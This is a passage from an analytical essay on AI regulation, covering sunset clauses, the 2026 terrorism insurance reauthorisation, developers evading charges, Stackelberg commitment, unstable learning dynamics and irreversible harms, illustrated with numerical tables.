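The House passed its 2026 bill to renew federal terrorism insurance by 373 votes to 15, and the Senate passed a different one by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The House version would raise the minimum loss for a certified attack from $5 million to $10 million from 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). Congress still had to agree on one text when the Senate's bill reached its latest stage on 5 October (LegiList, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026).

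Changes at past renewals, along with growth in premiums, have reduced the government's exposure (Insurance Journal, 2026). But no certified attack has ever triggered the programme, so Congress has never seen how it performs. Gersen's argument that legislators have better information at renewal depends on something having happened in the meantime. Rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would have the same problem.

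The programme survives because the organised interests all want it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked senators for the extension in its letter *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026), and insurers asked for it too. By contrast, the companies bound by section 272 gained from its end, and the FCC let it expire. Gersen mentions a similar case, the ten-year ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress let expire in 2004 despite proposals to keep it.

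Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the theory that renewal depends on who could accept a lapse. AI safety rules look more like section 272, since they restrict a few well-organised companies on behalf of a scattered public. But some developers support regulation, as Anthropic did with SB 53, and their support would matter more at a renewal than at the repeal of a permanent law.

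### What firms do as the date approaches

A firm can wait for a rule with a sunset clause to expire instead of complying. Suppose a safety system costs 2 units to install and saves the firm 1 unit a year in charges while the rule is in force. Under a five-year rule, the system is worth installing in the first three years but not in the last two, unless the firm expects a renewal. If a renewal would last another five years, a one-in-five chance of it is enough to justify installing the system with just over a year left.

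Long-lived investments are more sensitive. The developer that must live with its data centre's design for ten years now faces a charge of 1 that expires after three. If it thinks the charge may be renewed for the other seven years, its expected average charge is 0.3 plus 0.7 times the probability it assigns to renewal. With a = 2 and c = 1, the developer's choice and the regulator's loss are as follows.

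| Chance of renewal the developer expects | Average charge | Risk it builds in | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If nobody expects a law to expire, its sunset clause does little damage to the regulator's commitment, but it also puts no pressure on the legislature to revise the law. Quandt finds that sunset clauses work best when the threat of expiry is credible, which is also when firms have the most reason to hold back. Frazier argues that vague clauses leave firms guessing whether a law will last, and would have legislators state their criteria early and pay independent researchers to apply them.

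Insurers have to guess whether a programme will be renewed long before it expires, because their policies can run past the expiry date. A one-year policy sold in the middle of 2027, for example, would run past the scheduled end of the US terrorism insurance programme. Brokers were already warning of market uncertainty in September 2026, more than a year before the programme's expiry (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*).

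Firms can also prepare for a rule's expiry. Congress missed the deadline to renew the terrorism insurance programme at the end of 2014 and renewed it only in January 2015. Insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators, and these took effect automatically and removed customers' cover at once, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, a statement from Senator Crapo's office. The senator was arguing for a renewal, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to AI. A developer could have a model ready to release the day after a safety rule lapsed. If it published the model's weights, a renewal two weeks later could not undo the release.

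Sunset clauses also affect lobbying, because Gersen reasons that an interest group will pay less for a temporary benefit than for a permanent one. If a law is worth the same amount every year and the group values each year's benefit at nine-tenths of the previous year's, a five-year law is worth 41 per cent of a permanent one. But the group must pay again at each renewal, and legislators may collect more in total from a series of short deals. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that state legislatures use to limit the executive's influence over state boards.

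### Lapsing into something other than no rule

The effect of a sunset depends on what replaces the rule, and legislators can choose that. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). When that restriction on regulators expired, states could regulate again, so developers who wanted to keep it would have to win its renewal. By contrast, the European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold renews automatically if nobody objects.

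A legislature that expects the technology to become riskier could also make the rule tighten on the expiry date. If the charge in the numerical example doubled from 1 to 2 instead of lapsing, the regulator's loss would be the same as under the old charge if a had risen to 3, and lower if a had risen further. At a = 4 the loss would be 4, compared with 5 under the old charge and 8 with none. But if a were still 2, the doubled charge would give a loss of 2, the same as a lapse.

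If a charge on developers rose automatically unless legislators renewed the existing rate, developers would have a reason to bring legislators evidence that the increase was unnecessary. Legislators would have to judge evidence from the firms with the most to gain, and could end up extending the existing rate every few years.

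## Where does equilibrium analysis break down?

To choose a charge, a revision interval or what should apply after a rule expires, lawmakers have to predict how developers will respond. Most of the predictions so far describe an equilibrium and rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| A small change in the rule causes a small change in what the developer does | The best charge of 1, and the drift formulas |
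| Developers settle down while a rule is in force | The two-timescale results, and the charge that follows the harm |
| The regulator knows what developers want, or can find out | The regulator's best commitment |
| The regulator can still change the rule once it knows more | The best revision interval |
| Mistakes can be corrected | Learning from outcomes |

Another assumption, that developers do not plan ahead, already fails when a developer behaves badly on purpose to influence the next rule.

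### A developer that can escape

In the numerical example, the developer responds to a higher charge by taking a little less risk. Banks facing capital rules responded more abruptly, by moving assets into conduits. Suppose the developer can also escape the rule altogether at a fixed cost F. F might be the cost of moving its training abroad or redesigning a model to stay below a threshold. Under a limit on pretraining loss, it might be the cost of the extra later training that Kaplan warned about.

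A developer that escapes pays no charge and returns to its preferred risk, a. One that stays chooses x = a − θ. It then loses ½θ² by departing from its preferred risk and pays θ(a − θ) in charges, which add up to θa − ½θ². It therefore escapes when

θa − ½θ² > F.

With a = 2 and a charge of 1, the left side is 1.5. If F is below 1.5, the developer escapes, and the regulator bears the full harm of 2 and still pays 0.5 to run the charge. It loses 2.5, more than the 2 it would lose with no rule.

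The regulator can keep the developer by charging less. The highest charge that the developer will accept is a − √(a² − 2F).

| Cost of escape F | Best safe charge | Risk x | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| 0.875 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The regulator could not tell from small experiments that it was close to the limit. Suppose F is 1.2. Raising the charge from 0.70 to 0.73 lowers the loss from 1.09 to 1.07, so a further increase looks worthwhile. At 0.74 the developer escapes and the loss jumps to 2.27. Going back to 0.73 would not help, because the developer has already paid F and now does better outside the rule than under any charge.

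A well-set rule can also cross the limit even if the regulator doesn't change it. If F starts at 1.6 and falls by 10 per cent a year, a charge of 1 works for about seven months and then fails. If F stays at 1.6 and the developer's preferred risk rises by 1 a year, the charge fails after five weeks, and the loss jumps from 1.1 to 2.7. In the drift formulas, by contrast, the loss builds up gradually.

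Escape also reverses the advice to raise the charge as the technology becomes riskier. With F = 1.5, the best safe charge falls from 1 to 0.55 as a rises from 2 to 3, whereas the best charge without escape rises to 1.5. If the regulator charged 1.75 from the start in anticipation, the developer would leave immediately.

### Planning for the worst case

A regulator rarely knows what escape would cost. Suppose F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, with a = 2 and c = 1.

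| Charge | Why the regulator might choose it | Chance of escape | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Safe at the lowest possible F | 0% | 1.54 |
| 0.35 | Lowest expected loss | 14% | 1.51 |
| 0.59 | Right for the average F | 50% | 1.67 |
| 1.00 | Best if nobody can escape | 100% | 2.50 |

The regulator loses less than 0.03 here by planning for the worst case, and it needs to know only the lowest plausible F, not how likely each value is. The method helps much less when F might be close to zero, because the only safe charge is then also close to zero.

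A cap on risk may do better than a charge. If the regulator caps the risk at 1, the developer loses only ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5, because it pays nothing on the risk that remains. It will accept the cap as long as F is above 0.5. If the cap costs the regulator as much to run as a charge of 1, the regulator's loss is 1, so the cap does better than every charge in the table over this whole range of F. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is a cap of this kind. The regulator can also make escape more expensive, as Spain did when it required full capital for conduits.

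### Rules that depend on a tie

At the best safe charge, the developer is indifferent between staying and escaping, so the regulator can only hope that it stays. Rules that rely on chance, such as random audits, have the same problem. In Conitzer's game, the follower earns 1 by answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. If the leader commits to playing Down exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, but the leader earns 2.5 if the follower picks Right and only 0.5 if it picks Left.

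Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that such ties are the norm in games where each side chooses from a fixed list of actions. In almost all of these games, if the leader's best commitment involves chance, the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. If the best commitment is a single action, the follower almost always has only one best response. Airports and transit agencies have used Stackelberg models to schedule random patrols and fare inspections, so the case involving chance matters in practice.

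Von Stengel and Zamir showed that a leader can usually get almost the same payoff by moving slightly away from the tie. Bulinski and colleagues add that this protects the leader only if the follower makes no mistakes. If the leader in Conitzer's example plays Down 51 per cent of the time, a follower who mistakenly chooses Left lowers its own payoff by 0.02 and the leader's by 2.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) proposes a remedy. The leader assumes that the follower might choose any action whose payoff is within a small margin of its best one, and plans for whichever of these is worst for the leader. With a margin of 0.1, Conitzer's leader has to play Down slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, and it earns about 2.45 instead of 2.5. The leader doesn't need to know whether the follower might misread the rule or whether it has itself misjudged what the follower wants. An agency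 that audits just often enough to make cheating pointless should therefore audit somewhat more.

With several followers, the outcome also depends on which equilibrium they reach among themselves. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) warns that the leader should not count on the equilibrium it prefers, which may not be good for the followers. The set of possible equilibria is also very sensitive to the leader's choice, so a rule that is only approximately right can lead to quite different behaviour.

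### Developers that never settle

Under two-timescale results, the slow regulator can treat the fast developers as if they had already settled. That is reasonable with one developer, but several developers that keep reacting to each other may not settle at all.

Suppose five developers sell to the same customers, so taking a risk is less profitable when rivals take risks too. With a charge of 1, each developer's best response is 1 minus half of the others' total risk. In equilibrium, each chooses a risk level of 1/3. In the table, all five start at 0.4 and adjust simultaneously.

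| Round | Risk of each if all move the whole way to their best response | Risk of each if all move halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Developers that move all the way to their best response each round swing indefinitely between no risk and the highest risk, and their average risk is 0.5 instead of a third. A regulator that measured the harm in round 5 would think the charge was too high, and one that measured it in round 6 would think it far too low. Raising the charge makes the swings smaller but does not stop them. The developers settle if each closes less than two-thirds of the gap to its best response at a time, or if they take turns. With ten developers, that limit falls to about a third.

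In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that standard learning methods can become chaotic when drivers choosing between routes respond strongly to the delays they experience. Theorists had considered this setting very stable because it has essentially one equilibrium. On two identical roads whose delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, an even split is ideal. If everyone keeps switching to the same road, the average delay is 2⁴ = 16 times as high. The older proofs that drivers settle into equilibrium assume learning steps so small that drivers hardly react to delays.

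Piliouras and colleagues also show that low swap regret does not rule out chaos. An agency with low swap regret is still protected, on average, against a developer that tries to exploit it, but this long-run average is a poor guide to what happens in any particular year.

### A game in which no learning process works

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that in some games players cannot be guaranteed to reach equilibrium eventually. Economists' common reply to such examples, that "the players will eventually get there", therefore does not hold in general. The proof uses a game with three actions per player. Each cell shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

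| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Down | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Up and Left together form an equilibrium. From there the column player can shift gradually to Right without lowering its payoff, and every mixture on the way is also an equilibrium. The row player can then shift from Up to Middle in the same way. Four more shifts of this kind lead back to Up and Left, so the equilibria form a ring.

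In the theorem, a learning process is any fixed rule that determines where play goes next from each pair of strategies, subject to two conditions. First, play stays at an equilibrium once it gets there, since nobody has a reason to move. Second, some measure falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium, like the altitude of a ball rolling downhill, and has the same value all around the ring.

The proof then uses the fact that all possible pairs of strategies, including mixtures, form a solid four-dimensional object with no hole. If the measure fell at every point outside the ring, the process would gradually carry the whole object into a thin tube around the ring. The tube has a hole, and a continuous process of this kind cannot create one. So no such process exists, however much the players know about each other.

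The theorem has limited scope. In the game above, the equilibria form a ring only because of exact ties between payoffs, and almost all games lack such ties. For games without ties, Milionis and colleagues describe a process that always works, in which play moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium. But somebody has to find that equilibrium first, which may take impossibly long in a large game. The theorem also does not cover players who move at random. They will eventually come close to an equilibrium, though this too may take extremely long. A version for approximate equilibria covers a sizeable family of games, but it assumes that play stops at every approximate equilibrium.

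Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle to reaching equilibrium is computation. They conjecture that no process with steps that players can compute quickly will reach an equilibrium in every game, unless equilibria are easy to compute, which most computer scientists doubt. They have proved this only for some kinds of process, and show that the usual method of proof is unlikely to settle the rest.

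Simple learning does reach equilibrium in several well-studied classes of game, and the numerical example, which has one developer, converges from any starting point. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that in games with very many players, a simple process finds a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. The lack of a general guarantee is therefore a problem mainly for anyone who assumes convergence without checking the game.

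An older result is more worrying for AI. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that when players know only their own payoffs, no natural learning process is certain to reach equilibrium, even in games that have only one. Competing developers have roughly the same limited knowledge.

When developers do not settle, a regulator can still simulate them, as the table of five developers does on a very small scale, or predict a range of outcomes instead of a single point. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes replacing the equilibrium with the set of states to which play keeps returning, allowing for tiny errors. For the five developers that react fully, this set would include the swing between 0 and 1, and a cautious regulator would prepare for 1. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) give conditions under which the players' average total payoff is at least as good as at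 an equilibrium, even if play never settles. This guarantee covers only the players, so a regulator would have to check separately how the public fares.

### When the regulator misjudges the developer

A regulator sets its charge based on how it expects the developer to respond. If that expectation is only slightly wrong, the loss is small. In this table, the regulator charges 1 because it believes each unit of charge removes one unit of risk.

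| Risk removed per unit of charge | Loss under a charge of 1 | Loss under the best charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| −0.25 | 3.03 | 2.00 |

In the last row the charge makes things worse, perhaps because it drives work to less careful places. Misjudging the strength of the response does much less harm than misjudging its direction. A method that relies only on the direction, such as the one Vasileiou and colleagues propose, is therefore more robust than a precise calculation, as long as the regulator keeps checking that the direction has not changed.

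Learning more about the developer does not always help. *When the Correct Model Fails*, by Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, studies a leader that announces a plan for several steps and replans partway through, when it receives a new estimate of how the follower responds. The follower's true response never changes. The intended application is robots that must move around people. In one five-step example, the leader replans after three steps and holds either the correct belief or the same wrong belief throughout.

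| Leader's belief | Cost before replanning | Cost after replanning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,443.2 | 50.7 | 1,493.9 |
| Wrong | 1,227.7 | 162.9 | 1,390.6 |

The leader with the wrong belief seems to have done better because its plan misled the follower. It thought the follower would do more of the work, so it announced a plan in which it did little itself. The follower believed the plan and pushed almost twice as hard in the first step, and the leader then dropped it. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Announcing a plan and then dropping it would probably not work twice on the same developer.

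Across 1,000 simulated encounters for each setting, wrong beliefs sometimes gave the lowest cost, but the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost on average. A leader that kept updating its estimate did nearly as well. The findings of Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore give regulators no reason to stop studying developers, but regulators should distrust a single good result, since a rule can work well for a while because the regulator misunderstood the firms.

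The harder case for AI, which the paper leaves out, is a change in the developer's own aims. A company may take on new investors or start selling to the military. Evidence from before the change then misleads the regulator, especially if the regulator has a long memory. The regulator can limit the damage by giving recent evidence more weight, but it will then react more to chance events.

### The race against a growing industry

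Calculations of how often to revise a rule assume that the regulator will still be able to revise it. Callander (2025) doubts this in *Regulating AI*, arguing that society learns what a technology does mostly by using it, so the regulator learns only as the industry grows. But a growing industry also gains political power, which it can use to block the rules that the regulator has just learned are needed.

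In Collingridge's dilemma, control becomes expensive as a technology spreads. In Callander's account, the regulator may lose control altogether, even where the rule would cost little. He says an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where its voters live, how much money it has, and how sympathetic the public is. His main example is the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Money market funds also fit his account. By 1981, nine years after the first one opened, they were able to help defeat Paul Volcker's request for reserve requirements.

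An early guess can beat a later, informed decision if the industry can block high charges by the time the regulator is informed. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or to be as harmful as in the numerical example. A regulator that must choose now does best with a charge of 0.67, which gives an expected loss of 0.67 a year. Once it knew the truth, it would charge 1 for harmful AI and nothing for harmless AI, for an expected loss of 0.5 a year. But if the industry can by then block any charge above 0.4, the expected loss after learning is 0.68. The regulator would also have lost an expected 1 a year while it waited without a charge.

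The early charge is the better choice only if the industry cannot remove it later. This gives rigid procedure another use, because procedures that make it hard for a legislature to pass a strict rule against a strong industry may also make it hard to repeal one.

Callander suggests two ways to slow the loss of power. A legislature could hand AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes strong. It should choose the agency itself, because companies will look for the friendliest one if several have overlapping authority. He acknowledges that the industry might then capture the agency. A legislature could also keep the sources of political power in separate firms, for instance by keeping the companies with the most money apart from those with the most jobs and the most popular products.

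Regulating late may cause another problem. According to Callander, the first companies to succeed can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Newcomers then copy their approach to stay safe, and nobody explores the alternatives. A regulator that learned from such an industry would learn about only one kind of AI.

*Regulating AI* is a short essay with no formal model and no estimate of how fast power shifts. The record is also mixed, since OpenAI opposed SB 53 while Anthropic supported it. Callander hopes for this kind of public disagreement because rival firms may reveal what they know while lobbying against each other. But he and Li found that competition can make firms' advice less useful.

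### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Learning methods usually come with a guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks over time. The guarantee holds because each mistake causes a loss in only one round. If a mistake in the first round causes a loss of 1 in that round and every later one, the total loss after 100 rounds is 100, and the average never falls. A regulator that learns by trying slightly looser rules therefore can't rely on such a guarantee when the harm is permanent.

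Economists disagree about how cautious this should make a regulator, largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns. Callander summarises two of the main papers. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society can learn about harms before the industry grows, so it should wait. Joshua Gans assumes that people learn by using the technology. He works out when society should let the industry grow despite the risk, and when it should speed up that growth to learn sooner. He analyses reversible and irreversible adoption separately.

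The made-up technology that earlier illustrated the speed limit can also illustrate both arguments. It has a 60 per cent chance of producing a benefit to society of 1 a year for three years and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm of 2 a year. Each cell gives the best policy and its expected result.

| How society learns the truth in the first year | Harm stops when use stops | Harm continues once use begins |
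|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Wait a year: 1.2 | Wait a year: 1.2 |
| Only by using the technology | Use it, and stop if it is harmful: 1.0 | Never use it: 0 |

Waiting is best when the answer will become clear with time alone. If society can learn the answer only by using the technology, it should go ahead when it can reverse course. The worst case is when society can learn only through use and cannot undo that use.

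A limited trial can greatly improve the outcome in that last case. Suppose society uses the technology at a tenth of full scale in the first year, and the trial reveals the truth. Society then moves to full scale if the news is good and is stuck with a tenth of the harm if it is bad. The expected result is 1.02, slightly better than the 1.0 from using the technology at full scale when society can reverse course. The trial is worth running even if it has only a one in ten chance of revealing the truth.

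Such a trial could fail for AI in two ways. Some harms may appear only at full scale or after a long time, a possibility Koh and Sanguanmoo include in their model. A small release may also turn into full use, with an expected result of −0.6, for example if a developer publishes the model's weights.

An adaptive speed limit is the natural rule where a trial can stay small, because its worst-case guarantee already allows for deployment that nobody can undo. But the guarantee assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit, and both Callander's race and an easy escape would undermine that enforcement.

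Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The lessons are real, but a good outcome is weak evidence that not pausing was the right decision. In the example, a society that used the technology at full scale from the first day would come out ahead 60 per cent of the time, yet that would still be the wrong choice.
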